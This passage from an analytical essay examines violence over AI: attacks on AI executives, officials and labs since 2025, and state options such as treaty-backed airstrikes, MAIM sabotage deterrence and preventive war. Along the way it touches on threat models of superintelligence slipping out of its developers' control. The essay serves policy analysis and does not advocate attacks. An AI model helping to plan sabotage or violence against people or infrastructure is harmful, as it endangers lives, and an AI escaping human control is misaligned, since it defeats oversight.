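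AI makes this worse because a company can adopt an AI system in weeks, while court cases, retraining schemes and new laws take years. In the meantime, people may decide that complaining is useless, a belief that researchers regard as one of the most consistent conditions for political violence. Aggrieved people often use a remedy where one exists. For example, several families who blame chatbots for a relative's death have sued the companies.

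The accountability gap only partly explains the best-known attacks, since it is clear who is responsible for a councillor's vote or a chief executive's decision to build a model. When no one is clearly to blame, the self-defence case for force is weaker, but an angry person may still attack someone who did little to cause the harm because there is no obvious culprit.

Attackers may also switch to easier targets when executives hire more guards. The Soufan Center says its monitoring of online comments already shows this, because some of the most threatening language concerns local decisions about datacentres. A simpler explanation is that a councillor who approves a datacentre gives the neighbours a direct reason to be angry. The shooting at a councilman's home in Indianapolis happened four days before the attack on Altman's home, so any extra protection for executives after that attack cannot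 explain the shooting.

#### What people think technology endangers

Lubrano's own theory sorts grievances by what people believe is under threat: their livelihoods (material), their identity and sense of meaning (ontological), or the survival of humanity, nature or civilisation (existential). A translator who loses her job to AI could have both material and ontological grievances if she loses her income and comes to feel that her skill was never worth much.

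The two ways of sorting grievances largely overlap, but they treat extinction differently. Lubrano treats it as a separate kind of threat, whereas the account based on institutions treats it mainly as a failure of government. The second view suggests that an effective treaty might reassure people who fear extinction, but it would not satisfy the extremists Lubrano studies, who see all technology as one "mega-machine" and want to dismantle it.

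#### Why so few people attack

Grievances about AI are very common, but very few of the people who hold them carry out attacks. If 100 million Americans were aggrieved and ten of them attacked someone in a year, that would be one person in 10 million. Researchers who trace violence to grievance reply that grievance is necessary for violence but not sufficient. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test, because when so many people are aggrieved, almost any number of attacks would fit it.

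Some factor besides grievance must explain why one person attacks when others with the same complaint do not. It could be a personal crisis, mental illness, an online community that approves of violence, or the example of an earlier attacker. A theory of grievance may help predict whom attackers will target, but it is of very little use in predicting who will become an attacker.

### Attacks and threats since 2025

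#### Fear of extinction

In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a report that a cofounder and former leader of Stop AI might want to harm the company's employees. He had abandoned the group's commitment to nonviolence. Stop AI said it had alerted the police and OpenAI. The man went missing, and the accusation that he made threats remains unproven.

According to the authorities, a 20-year-old man from Texas threw a firebomb at Altman's home at about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026 and set fire to an outside gate. He had written about "our impending extinction", according to court documents (Lozano and Oyekanmi, Associated Press, 2026). Prosecutors say he then went to OpenAI's headquarters and told security guards he wanted to burn down the building and kill everyone inside. They also say he was carrying a list of AI executives' names and addresses.

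Lubrano quotes a manifesto attributed to the man, which says he must "set an example" if he is to encourage others to kill. Months earlier, he had reportedly talked on a podcast about "Luigi'ing" chief executives, a reference to Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors charged with killing the head of the insurance company UnitedHealthcare in December 2024.

The accused man pleaded not guilty on 5 May to state charges of attempted murder and attempted arson (Rodriguez, 2026, *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*). He also faces federal charges. His lawyer called the case "a property crime at best" because nobody was injured (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*). In June the police were looking for a young woman who had phoned his hotel to request a late checkout and who they thought might have helped him (Maxwell,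 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*).

*Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the defence. At a hearing on 8 July, the man's lawyer said that his client had been suffering from acute psychosis and was now receiving treatment. The judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August, so no court had yet ruled on whether the accusations were true. If the lawyer is right, the case is weaker evidence of how fear of AI affects people in general, though that fear could still have influenced the man's choice of target.

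#### Disputes over datacentres

On 6 April 2026 someone fired 13 shots into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councilman, and left a note that read "No Data Centers". Gibson had supported a proposed datacentre in his district less than a week earlier. The note and the timing suggest that the attacker was motivated by opposition to the datacentre.

Other local disputes have become heated without going that far. *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) describes threats against local officials and the arrest of residents at public meetings. The threats belong in a count of intimidation, but most of the arrests do not, because police can remove a resident simply for refusing to stop speaking.

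#### Loss of work

None of the attacks described here is known to be the work of someone who lost a job to AI. The closest case is an April 2026 fire at a warehouse in Ontario, California. Federal prosecutors accuse a worker there of starting it because of low pay. Warehouse jobs are among those most exposed to automation, but he is not known to have mentioned AI.

#### Older anarchist causes

Most of the recent incidents in Europe come from movements that opposed industrial society or the state long before chatbots existed. Lubrano reports that early in 2026 the Vulkangruppe, a German sabotage group, burned power cables in Berlin and left thousands without electricity. The group had sabotaged Tesla in 2024. On the night of the Indianapolis shooting, an anarchist cell allegedly damaged electrical equipment near Bourges in France, which cut power to arms factories. A few days earlier, police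 in Rome detained an anarcho-primitivist, someone who wants to abolish industrial civilisation, for allegedly planning terrorist acts inspired by Kaczynski. He allegedly ran an Instagram page with more than 200,000 followers.

*Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026), from the Global Network on Extremism and Technology, distinguishes extremists who mainly want to destroy a technology, or all industrial technology, from those who use hostility to technology to support a different goal, such as bringing down the state. The second group would still have most of its reasons for violence if a law made AI safe.

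#### The Montreal laboratory

The most recent case is the hardest to classify. In mid-September 2026, vandals smashed the windows of a building belonging to Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, and painted slogans on it, including "burn the data centers". They also damaged an AI company's building nearby. Police said about ten people seemed to be responsible. They questioned a 25-year-old woman and released her without conditions (Wilkins 2026, *Protestors Ransack AI Lab*).

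Wilkins connects the attack with anxiety about an AI doomsday and calls it a "microcosm" of public feeling. Little evidence supports either claim. The slogan mentions datacentres rather than extinction, and ten vandals are a poor sample of the public.

#### What to count

The count of anti-AI violence is much larger if it includes every violent person with opinions about AI, rather than only attacks meant to stop AI. For example, HSToday's *Eco-Radicalism, Insurrectionary Anarchism, and Eco-Fascism* mentions the Zizians, a small American group with unusual beliefs about AI, in its discussion of anti-technology extremism. Prosecutors have charged several people linked to the group over killings, but the alleged victims included a landlord and a border agent, and no AI developers.

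### How likely further attacks are

Lubrano sees a "quiet escalation" over the past 15 years and expects attacks on people and infrastructure to continue. He warns that the attack on Altman's home could inspire imitators. But nobody has compiled a comprehensive global database of anti-technology attacks, and existing databases often misclassify them. Many list Kaczynski as an environmentalist. Without a reliable count of earlier attacks, it is hard to know how much of the apparent increase comes from journalists paying more attention to AI.

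The few known cases still allow a rough calculation. If attacks happen independently at an average rate of *r* per year, the chance of at least one in the next year is:

*1 − e⁻ʳ*

North America had three attacks in about six months, in Indianapolis, San Francisco and Montreal, which is a rate of six a year. At that rate, the chance of another attack within a year is 99.8%. The rate is probably too high, because the six months were chosen for containing the attacks, but even at one attack a year the chance is 63%. Attacks may also not be independent, since those that inspire imitators would tend to come in clusters. Someone will probably attack an AI-related target again soon, but we can't tell from this calculation whether the attack will kill anyone or whether a sustained campaign will follow.

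Online threats are a weaker guide to violence because most people who make them never act on them. The Soufan Center found that a small but growing number of comments about AI were violent, and that the most common threat was to sabotage datacentres. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* advises analysts to look for signs of preparation, such as interest in a specific target, instead of treating opposition to AI as a warning sign.

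The available polls measure approval of political violence in general, not of attacks on AI companies. GNET quotes a study that found a "robust association" between fear of technology and support for political violence among American adults. This does not show that the fear causes the support, since people who distrust institutions might be more likely to have both.

Support for political violence in general has meanwhile fallen. Dolan (2026), in *Support for political violence drops across the board*, reported that, ahead of the 2026 midterm elections, Americans of all political leanings had become less willing to commit physical harm. Garen Wintemute, director of the UC Davis Centers for Violence Prevention, writes in *Political Violence*, the centres' summary of surveys made since 2022, that a spiral of escalating violence is "not inevitable".

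These results are reassuring about the country as a whole, but people can respond very differently to an attack on a particular person. In an Emerson College poll taken about a week after the killing of UnitedHealthcare's chief executive, 41% of voters aged 18 to 29 called the killing at least somewhat acceptable. The Soufan Center found some messages of support for the attack on Altman's home, though far fewer than after that killing. A handful of people can carry out an attack, so a fall in average support does not guarantee fewer attacks.

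### Whether job losses could cause a revolt

Some forecasters worry less about lone attackers than about mass unemployment. The Soufan Center (2025) warned that AI's effect on employment could drive violence, and that what people believe about job losses might matter more than the true number. It found frequent calls in discussions of datacentres to destroy them before they destroyed people's livelihoods. In a 2026 briefing, it expected the true scale of violent resistance to become clear as AI replaces more workers. Émile Torres goes much further, predicting a mass revolt against a "posthuman elite".

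A revolt would first require AI to remove jobs faster than people could find new ones. Amodei has warned that AI could eliminate about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. If employers instead gradually stop hiring, the loss will fall on young people who never got a first job, and there may be no day when thousands of people are dismissed together.

The unemployed would also have to blame AI or its owners, but they might instead blame immigrants, foreign competition, the government or themselves. And the government would have to fail to compensate them, because a generous state income could remove the most urgent reason to revolt.

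Finally, they would have to act together and use violence. The Swing rioters were neighbours who did the same work and knew which farmers owned the machines. Accountants who lose their jobs in a hundred cities have no such advantage, although they could organise online. Unemployment can also make people passive. In the early 1930s the sociologists Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose factory had closed, and found that most villagers had become resigned and had withdrawn from public life, including politics.

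The Soufan Center's closest example is from Nepal, where demonstrators set fire to a datacentre in Kathmandu in 2025 and disrupted internet access across the country. It was not an AI datacentre, and the protesters were angry about corruption and inequality as well as unemployment. The attack shows that crowds may target computing infrastructure during an uprising, but it is little evidence that AI would cause one.

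A revolt over jobs is therefore possible but depends on several conditions, any of which could fail. Mass protest, strikes and votes for parties that promise to restrict AI seem more likely, at least while people expect those methods to work.

### What followed the attacks

The man accused in the Altman case had joined a group that wants to pause AI development and often posted on its online forum. The Soufan Center reported that the group and many others concerned about AI later distanced themselves from the attack and from violence in general.

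Companies and police are taking security more seriously. AlterNet's *Americans are fighting rapid technological change*, which draws on reporting by The Guardian, says leading AI companies are hiring experts in national security and counter-terrorism and the FBI has promised to prosecute violent attacks aggressively. It also reports that SpaceX paid $4 million in a year to Elon Musk's private security firm, twice as much as two years before. That spending was for the year before the April attacks, so the attacks cannot have caused it. The killing of UnitedHealthcare's chief executive may have been one reason for the increase, but Musk's fame gives him many other reasons to need security.

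US authorities have also begun to treat opposition to technology as a category of threat. *US law enforcement warns of "anti-tech extremism" as AI hatred grows* describes more than 1,000 pages of unpublished official reports on "anti-technology extremists". In September, Krištopaitytė (2026) reported in *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists* that the company was preparing to monitor activists itself. A company has good reason to watch for threats to its staff, but a system that tracks activism in general would also collect information about lawful critics.

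Such monitoring is likely to flag far more innocent people than attackers. Suppose that ten out of 100 million people with grievances about AI are planning an attack. Even a system that detects nine of the ten and wrongly flags only one in a thousand of the others would flag about 100,000 innocent people. If police questioned all of them, many would have a new reason to distrust the government. Lubrano warns that treating ordinary concerns about technology as a security problem strengthens the most radical groups, because it seems to confirm what they say about the state.

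There is no good evidence that the attacks changed AI policy. New York's halt on building large datacentres followed months of organised local opposition. The value of US datacentre projects that opponents blocked or delayed roughly halved from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, which included the April attacks. This fall is not evidence that violence helped the campaigns, though it does not prove that violence hurt them, because such totals vary for many reasons.

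The stigma that opponents of violence predicted has not clearly appeared either. The Annenberg survey found that opposition to local datacentres rose over a period that included the Indianapolis shooting and the attack on Altman's home, so the violence apparently did not turn the public against that cause. Nobody seems to have measured whether the violence damaged the reputation of people who warn about extinction, a group much more closely associated with the accused man.

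### Whether warnings or hype are to blame

Garry Tan blamed the attack on Altman's home on the ideology of people who warn about extinction. The accused man's alleged writings give this claim some support. The Soufan Center thinks his online history suggests that he moved from an interest in AI safety to fear of extinction and finally to approval of martyrdom.

Warnings about extinction contain much of the reasoning someone would need to justify an attack. They describe a catastrophe and name the companies risking it, and many add that governments are failing to respond. A reader who believes all this would need to accept only two more claims, that lawful means are useless and that an attack would help.

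But people who publicise a danger can influence an attacker without being to blame for the attack. If a newspaper truthfully reports that a factory is poisoning a river, and a reader burns the factory down, most people would not hold the newspaper responsible unless it had encouraged him. Warnings about the dangers of AI have also reached a huge number of people who did nothing violent. The heads of AI companies, including Altman, have given the same warnings, so blaming everyone who publicised the risk would mean blaming the victim too. And if the danger is real, keeping quiet about it could lead to far more deaths than the warnings do.

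Others blame the industry's own language. *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) reports experts' view that presenting AI as both disruptive and inevitable can create a sense of desperation. Someone who hears an executive predict that AI will take most jobs and that nobody can stop it may conclude that voting and protesting are pointless. Lubrano, quoted in AlterNet, similarly says that when governments are too busy or indifferent to regulate, "then people affected are going to take action".

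The two explanations are compatible, since a person could hear from campaigners that AI will kill everyone and from the industry that no law will prevent it. Some campaigners also encourage hopelessness by saying that there is almost no time left. Nobody has measured how much either kind of talk contributes to violence, and there are too few cases to tell. Neither can explain all the violence. Warnings of extinction are clearly relevant only to the Altman case and the threats attributed to Stop AI's former leader. The Indianapolis note was about datacentres, and the Vulkangruppe was sabotaging companies years earlier.

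People who believe the risk of extinction is high can still avoid making violence more likely by explaining what readers can lawfully do and refusing to call individual researchers murderers. Company leaders can stop describing the AI they are choosing to build as inevitable. Governments can offer people a real say in decisions about AI, as Lubrano recommends. A legislature that dropped a good AI law because an attacker also wanted it would be letting the attacker decide its policy, though some officials may fear that regulating AI after an attack would reward the attacker.

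## Force used by states: treaties, sabotage and war

States can threaten every AI developer in the world at once, which no lone attacker can do. They also have armies and nuclear weapons, so a mistake by a state could kill far more people than any terrorist has.

### A worldwide ban backed by airstrikes

In *TIME* in 2023, Yudkowsky proposed airstrikes to enforce an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He thought nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to keep the ban in force. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he added that nobody should break the taboo on using nuclear weapons first, since a conventional missile would be enough.

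*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by his colleagues Scher, Abecassis and others, turned the idea into a draft treaty led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so companies had passed the limit before the treaty was written. People could keep using existing AI models, but anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips where inspectors could monitor them.

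The draft also restricts research, because better methods would soon defeat a limit on computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold every year. At that rate, a system that takes 10²⁵ operations today would need far fewer three years from now:

*10²⁵ ÷ 3³ ≈ 3.7 × 10²³*

That is below the limit, so a company could legally use enough computing to build a system that the treaty was meant to prevent.

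Except in emergencies, members would start with sanctions, visa bans and appeals to the UN Security Council. If those failed, any member with credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence could sabotage, seize or destroy the hardware. It would have to state publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop, and it could not annex territory or use the attack to overthrow a government. A council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would review the attack afterwards.

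These rules would apply even to countries that never signed. A member could leave only after giving a year's notice and surrendering or disabling its large clusters of chips. If it later tried to build superintelligence, the other members could still attack it. The draft is meant to prevent a repeat of what happened with North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built weapons despite sanctions.

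The force needed to enforce a ban depends on what governments expect to gain by cheating. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the usual case for racing as a table of payoffs. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that is at least as good as the best people at every kind of mental work. Two countries get 3 each if both hold back and 2 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does.

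Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this picture leaves out most of the harm from racing, because the winner could also lose control of its AI. If that risk halves the value of racing, a country that races alone gets 2, less than the 3 it would get if both held back. It would still race if it expected its rival to, since it would get 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Two governments that saw the risk this way would need reliable inspections much more than bombers.

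Few governments see it this way yet. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty does not exist. According to *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, the US and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks, which is still far from inspecting each other's chips.

### Whether lawful force is different in kind

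Yudkowsky thinks lawful force differs in kind from private violence because people can foresee and avoid it. A government can avoid losing a datacentre by not building an illegal one. If everyone understands the threat, nobody should have to carry it out. He thinks polite, vague warnings have helped to cause wars. On one account, Hitler invaded Poland partly because he mistook British diplomats' soft language for weakness, and Saddam Hussein may have made a similar mistake about the United States before invading Kuwait.

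The distinction is real, but predictable force can still be unjust, as Yudkowsky accepts. A landlord may predictably take two-thirds of every peasant's harvest, for example. The night staff at an illegal datacentre may also not know that their government has broken a treaty, in which case they could no more avoid a missile than a terrorist's bomb.

A government can avoid an attack only if its enemies know, and believe, what it is doing. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over weapons of mass destruction. Iraq no longer had any, so it could not save itself by giving them up. UN inspectors had been searching the country for almost four months and had found no stockpiles.

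An airstrike could also start a nuclear war. If North Korea, which may have about 50 nuclear bombs, had an illegal datacentre, Yudkowsky would have diplomats warn it to shut the datacentre down or see it destroyed. He doubts that North Korea would respond with nuclear weapons, since its leaders know what would happen to them if they did. He also doesn't think everyone else should give up a ban that he believes protects all life on Earth because one country might use its bombs.

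Whether that is reasonable depends heavily on the target. Suppose a strike on a small nuclear power carries a 1% risk of a nuclear exchange that kills 100 million people. That is a million expected deaths. With 8 billion people alive, the strike would have to reduce the risk of extinction by more than 0.0125 percentage points to save more lives, on average, than it took. Anyone who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone will believe it does. But suppose a strike on China or the United States carries a 30% risk of a war that kills 2 billion. That is 600 million expected deaths. The strike would then have to reduce the risk of extinction by more than 7.5 percentage points, which it probably wouldn't do if it delayed the project by only a few months.

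### Sabotage without a treaty

Rivals might also restrain one another without an agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang later took charge of AI at Meta.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that if one country raced to build superintelligence, its rivals would be in danger of being dominated by that country or, if it lost control of the AI, killed by the AI. The rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished, and a country that expected sabotage would not make the attempt. The rivals could begin with spying and secret interference, then move to open cyberattacks. Physical attacks on datacentres would come last, and Hendrycks and colleagues think they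 would probably be unnecessary. They believe that this threat of sabotage already exists between the great powers, and that governments only have to recognise it and keep it stable.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney broke the argument into three claims, using the example of an American project that threatens China. He gave a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. He gave a 60% chance that China, if it expected this, would delay the project by at least six months through sabotage or attack, and a 60% chance that the United States would respond to such a delay by backing down rather than risking a world war.

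*0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25*

The percentages are one analyst's guesses, but they show that the argument's conclusion can be unlikely to be true even when each step is more likely than not.

#### Visible progress

Deterrence works only if rivals can see how far a project has got. Leading companies currently train their models on many thousands of chips in very large buildings, and Delaney expects Chinese intelligence to follow American work closely. The AI's abilities are harder to observe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that nobody can count AI as they count planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong.

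Barnett and Scher (2025) say in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that security must also be strong enough to keep advanced AI away from terrorists but weak enough for rival states to spy on the project and sabotage it. No company would choose that level of security for its own sake, and few could achieve it.

#### Clear red lines

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, and earlier in some fields than in others. If so, there may be no obvious moment to attack. Delaney adds that the United States could enlarge its training runs gradually so that no single increase seemed worth a war.

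Delaney also gives the best reply, which is that vague threats can still deter. NATO has never said exactly what a Russian drone would have to do before a member shot it down, but Russia would probably send more drones if it knew that nobody would respond. However, misjudging when China would attack a datacentre on American soil could lead to millions of deaths rather than the loss of a drone.

#### The ability and will to act

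Hendrycks and colleagues think large AI projects are easy to disrupt and hard to protect. Building datacentres deep underground could take three to five times as long as building ordinary ones, and rivals could interfere during construction. Mazarr, of the RAND Corporation, doubts that either superpower could destroy the other's AI industry. The attacker would have to hit hundreds of sites in the other's homeland, which he thinks neither could do without nuclear weapons. If a country finished building its new AI before its rivals attacked, that AI might prevent the attack.

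A government that could attack might still choose not to. China might fear American retaliation or expect to catch up by stealing the finished model. Delaney counts a delay of only six months as success, so even his 25% is not the chance that MAIM would stop superintelligence.

#### Controlled escalation

Countries would also have to keep sabotage from growing into war. Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to make clear in advance how they would respond to each kind of project, build datacentres far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks a datacentre that only runs chatbots. These precautions would be sensible under any policy.

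Mazarr's objection is more basic. Nuclear deterrence worked because both sides could retaliate after any attack, so neither could gain by striking first. Under MAIM, each side has to be ready to strike first, on uncertain intelligence, against a danger it may be unable to stop if it waits even a few weeks. He and his RAND colleagues warned that this could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

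Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high in a world of mutual sabotage and low under an internationally agreed halt, which they favour. Their comparison is a little unfair, since countries willing to agree to a halt would already be less likely to fight. Even so, sabotage is a poor substitute for an agreement when one is available.

Mazarr would prefer the superpowers to promise not to attack each other's AI, watch each other closely, stay roughly level and make their societies harder to damage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends resilience over threats. This approach would probably make war less likely, but it would not stop anyone from building superintelligence, so it offers little to people who think superintelligence itself would kill them. It could also hinder a later treaty, because Mazarr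 suggests hiding and dispersing parts of the AI industry to protect them from attack, which would also make them harder for inspectors to find.

### When a state might start a preventive war

A country that is losing ground to a rival may prefer to fight before the gap widens. The political scientist James Fearon explained in 1995 why the two might fail to reach a deal even if both would be better off with one. Suppose they are dividing something worth 100, and in a war today each would win half of it but lose 10 in the fighting. The declining country can get 40 by fighting now. If it waits until its rival has a decisive advantage, the rival can leave it with 10. The rival could promise to leave it 45 for ever, but nothing would force the rival to keep that promise once it was stronger.

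AGI could create this problem if one country were about to become overwhelmingly powerful. Nuclear weapons change the calculation by increasing the losses from war. If each side loses 60 in a war, fighting now leaves the declining country with −10, so it does better to accept the 10 it would get without fighting.

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, Burdette and Demelash (2025) developed a framework of the political conditions that make preventive war more or less likely and applied it to three scenarios involving AGI. They concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. One plausible reason is that a country that already has AGI might expect to win with few losses, while a country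 without it would be attacking a stronger opponent.

Rendall and colleagues also doubt that governments would start a war over something many of them still regard as science fiction. The leading AI powers both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either attacking the other over an activity that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and colleagues think a government might take that risk again if it saw that a rival's AI had begun to improve itself very quickly. Taiwan adds to the danger of war because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it.

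These reasons for calm depend partly on leaders' ignorance about AI. The newsletter Import AI, discussing the RAND research, described the dilemma this creates for government advisers. Persuading leaders that AI will transform the balance of power may make an attack more likely, but saying nothing will leave them unprepared.

American analysts have started to discuss attacks openly. CNAS recommends that officials rehearse an American intervention against a Chinese AGI project to work out what might prompt one and what form it could take. Its report also raises the possibility of preventive strikes on Chinese datacentres after a surprise breakthrough. But it argues that AGI would not automatically make a country dominant, because the country would still have to turn it into wealth and military power. If that is right, a state would have much less to fear from coming second, and therefore much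 less reason to attack.

### What just war theory and the UN Charter allow

Just war theorists judge a war by whether it has a just cause, a legitimate authority behind it and a reasonable chance of success, and whether it is proportionate and a last resort. Most accept some pre-emptive attacks, but they are much more suspicious of preventive war, because almost any country can claim that a rival may threaten it one day.

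The traditional legal standard for pre-emption comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces burned in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. The US secretary of state, Daniel Webster, wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". An attack on a country halfway through training an AI model would not usually meet that standard.

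The philosopher Michael Walzer proposed a looser standard in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). A state may strike first if an enemy clearly intends to injure it, is actively preparing to do so, and would become much more dangerous if the state waited. Superintelligence fits the last condition well, because resistance might be impossible after a certain point. The first condition is harder to meet, because a government that hopes to cure cancer with AI does not intend to injure anyone, though one that announced a bid for world domination would.

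Force may sometimes be justified against a country that intends no harm. Suppose a country's scientists mean well but are about to run an experiment that will probably release a deadly virus across the world. Neighbouring countries could surely use some force to stop it. This is the best moral argument for enforcing a ban on superintelligence, and it resembles the view that people can be liable for a threat they created recklessly. But the neighbours need good evidence that the virus is deadly. Governments disagree about whether superintelligence would be deadly, and a country that sincerely thinks it is safe will regard an airstrike as aggression.

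International law is stricter. The UN Charter forbids states to use or threaten force against one another. Article 51 allows them to defend themselves "if an armed attack occurs", and the Security Council may authorise force against a threat to peace. Some governments read Article 51 as permitting a strike against a clearly imminent attack, but few accept that it permits preventive war.

Scher and colleagues justify their treaty's airstrikes under Article 51 of the UN Charter, arguing that the speed of the danger may require states to act first, which is a very broad reading of the article. Calling an attack a "Protective Action" would not make it legal either, since a treaty can't bind countries that haven't joined it, and the Charter prevails over any treaty that conflicts with it. MAIM has the same problem because it consists of standing threats, and the International Court of Justice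 said in 1996 that if a use of force would be illegal, so is a declared readiness to use it.

A better route is through the Security Council, which could declare an attempt to build superintelligence a threat to international peace and authorise force without waiting for an attack. The action would then have recognised authority, and it would be harder for one state to use AI as a pretext. But the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto a resolution, so the council could act against North Korea but not against the countries most likely to build superintelligence.

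Governments have often acted without the council. Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet computer worm, which damaged Iranian centrifuges in about 2010, and the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. These cases show that states will attack a programme they fear, but that does not make the attacks lawful. The airstrikes also did not bring peace. By March 2026 the United States and Iran were in conflict again, and Iran bombed Amazon datacentres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain.

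### Israel's strike on Osirak

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a nuclear reactor that France was building for Iraq near Baghdad. Israel said Iraq would use the reactor to make plutonium for bombs. Iraq had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted international inspections, whereas Israel had not signed.

Israel had a fairly good argument that bombing was a last resort. It had spent years trying to persuade France to drop Iraq's reactor project. Its leaders also said they had to act before the reactor started up, because bombing it later could spread radioactive material over Baghdad. The threat was years away, but the chance to remove it safely was about to disappear. People who want to stop an AI project before it can defend itself make much the same argument.

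The strike killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer, a small number if it prevented a nuclear war. But no international body had authorised it, and the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned it as a clear violation of the UN Charter.

Whether the attack on the Osirak reactor slowed Iraq down is still disputed. Defenders of the attack point out that France never rebuilt the reactor and that Iraq had no nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. But *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, draws on Iraqi sources and concludes that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons and that Iraq had no dedicated weapons programme before the attack. Saddam Hussein started one in secret afterwards. The programme was badly run and had to enrich uranium, which was slower and harder, but ten years later Iraq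 was close to being able to build a bomb. The 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the programme.

On this evidence, the strike closed one route to a bomb and gave Iraq a stronger motive to find another. A strike does not always have this effect. Israel destroyed a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007, and Syria never rebuilt it, though a civil war began there four years later.

An attack on an AI project would be harder than the one on Osirak. Osirak was a single building that had taken years to construct, whereas a country that loses a datacentre may have others, along with copies of its models and the people who made them. If it could buy more chips, it might recover within months, so an airstrike would achieve much more under a treaty that already controlled the supply of chips. China could also retaliate far more strongly than Iraq, which could do little in 1981 because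 it was at war with Iran and had no nuclear weapons.

### When force would cause what it is meant to prevent

A strike is most likely to start a major war when the target has nuclear weapons and believes its survival depends on the AI project. Attacking such a state would risk one catastrophe to prevent another. The danger is greater if neither side can tell what the other's AI can do. Rendall and colleagues point out that secret cyberattacks may have already crippled one side's defences without its knowledge, so both could enter a war expecting to win. They also worry that a race would tempt nuclear powers to automate launch decisions, which would leave people less time to correct a mistake.

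Force could also bring about the domination it is meant to prevent. A government that destroyed its rivals' datacentres and kept building its own would be seizing a monopoly, even if it claimed to be acting for safety. Burdette and Demelash consider this kind of attack relatively more likely.

Even a ban adopted in good faith would give its enforcers unusual power, which they might be reluctant to give up. Under the draft treaty, inspecting a suspicious site requires the consent of the whole council, so the United States and China could each block an inspection at home. They would also run intelligence operations against each other, which would help detect violations. But Brazil or India could be bombed over a project of a kind that their own inspectors had no right to look for in Nevada or Inner Mongolia. Adding members to the council would make the treaty fairer but decisions slower.

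Enforcement would be safer as well as fairer if the enforcing state accepted the same limits. Delaney expects that if China sabotaged American AI while racing ahead itself, the United States would probably escalate. If China stopped its own work and let inspectors confirm it, American leaders could slow down without fearing they were handing China the lead.

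## Acting before it is too late, and acting under uncertainty

People who expect to lose control slowly have a reason to resist early, because the process could take away their means of resisting it. This is probably the best argument for using force against gradual disempowerment. It requires only the prediction that people who could revolt now will be unable to later, so it applies even if no one intends harm and no one's life is in immediate danger.

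### How the power to resist could disappear

A revolt against a well-armed government usually depends on how many people take part. Soldiers can shoot some of a crowd but not all of it, and once a few soldiers decide that the government will fall and change sides, the others find it safer to follow. Successful rebels therefore often win over the army instead of defeating it. Workers add pressure by refusing to run the railways and power stations.

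AI could remove all these sources of strength, because strikers lose their leverage once software can do their jobs, and drones don't defect as soldiers sometimes do. Kulveit and colleagues think a state with advanced AI might also predict unrest and stop it before it puts pressure on the government.

*Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* places this in a longer history. On one standard account, autocracies had the advantage when highly trained, armoured horsemen dominated the battlefield. Guns shifted the advantage towards states that could raise huge numbers of ordinary men. Elections also became a less destructive substitute for civil war, because a movement with a chance of winning a war usually had a chance of winning a vote. If robots do the fighting, the size of a movement is a much weaker guide to who would win a war, and a government that loses an election has less reason to leave office.

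A state income would not make up for this, because a later government could stop paying it, and people whom that government neither needed nor feared could not force it to resume.

### Whether numbers would still count

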